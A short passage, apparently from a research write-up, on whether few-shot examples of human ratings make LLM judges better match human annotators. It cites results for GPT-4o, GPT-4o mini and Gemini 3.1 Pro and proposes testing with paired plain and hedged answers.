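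Examples of human ratings might help more. Calderon and colleagues added four rated examples to the prompt, and the models' average advantage over human annotators (the mean of $\rho_j^f$) rose in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On summaries, GPT-4o mini went from beating none of the annotators to beating 77% of them on average. But on emotional support, GPT-4o went from beating 55% of the annotators to beating 3%. In the newer test by Omar and colleagues, examples raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate from 65% to 80% of datasets, but the rate across all judges was slightly lower with examples (35.3%) than without (37.3%).

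These examples showed people's ratings of ordinary items, so they may have taught the judge how strict people are but not how they react to a particular cue. To teach that reaction, an evaluator could include plain and hedged versions of the same answers, with readers' ratings of each. The evaluator could then run the audit with and without these pairs, on answers that don't appear in the prompt, to see whether $\Delta_J$ moves closer to $\Delta_H$.
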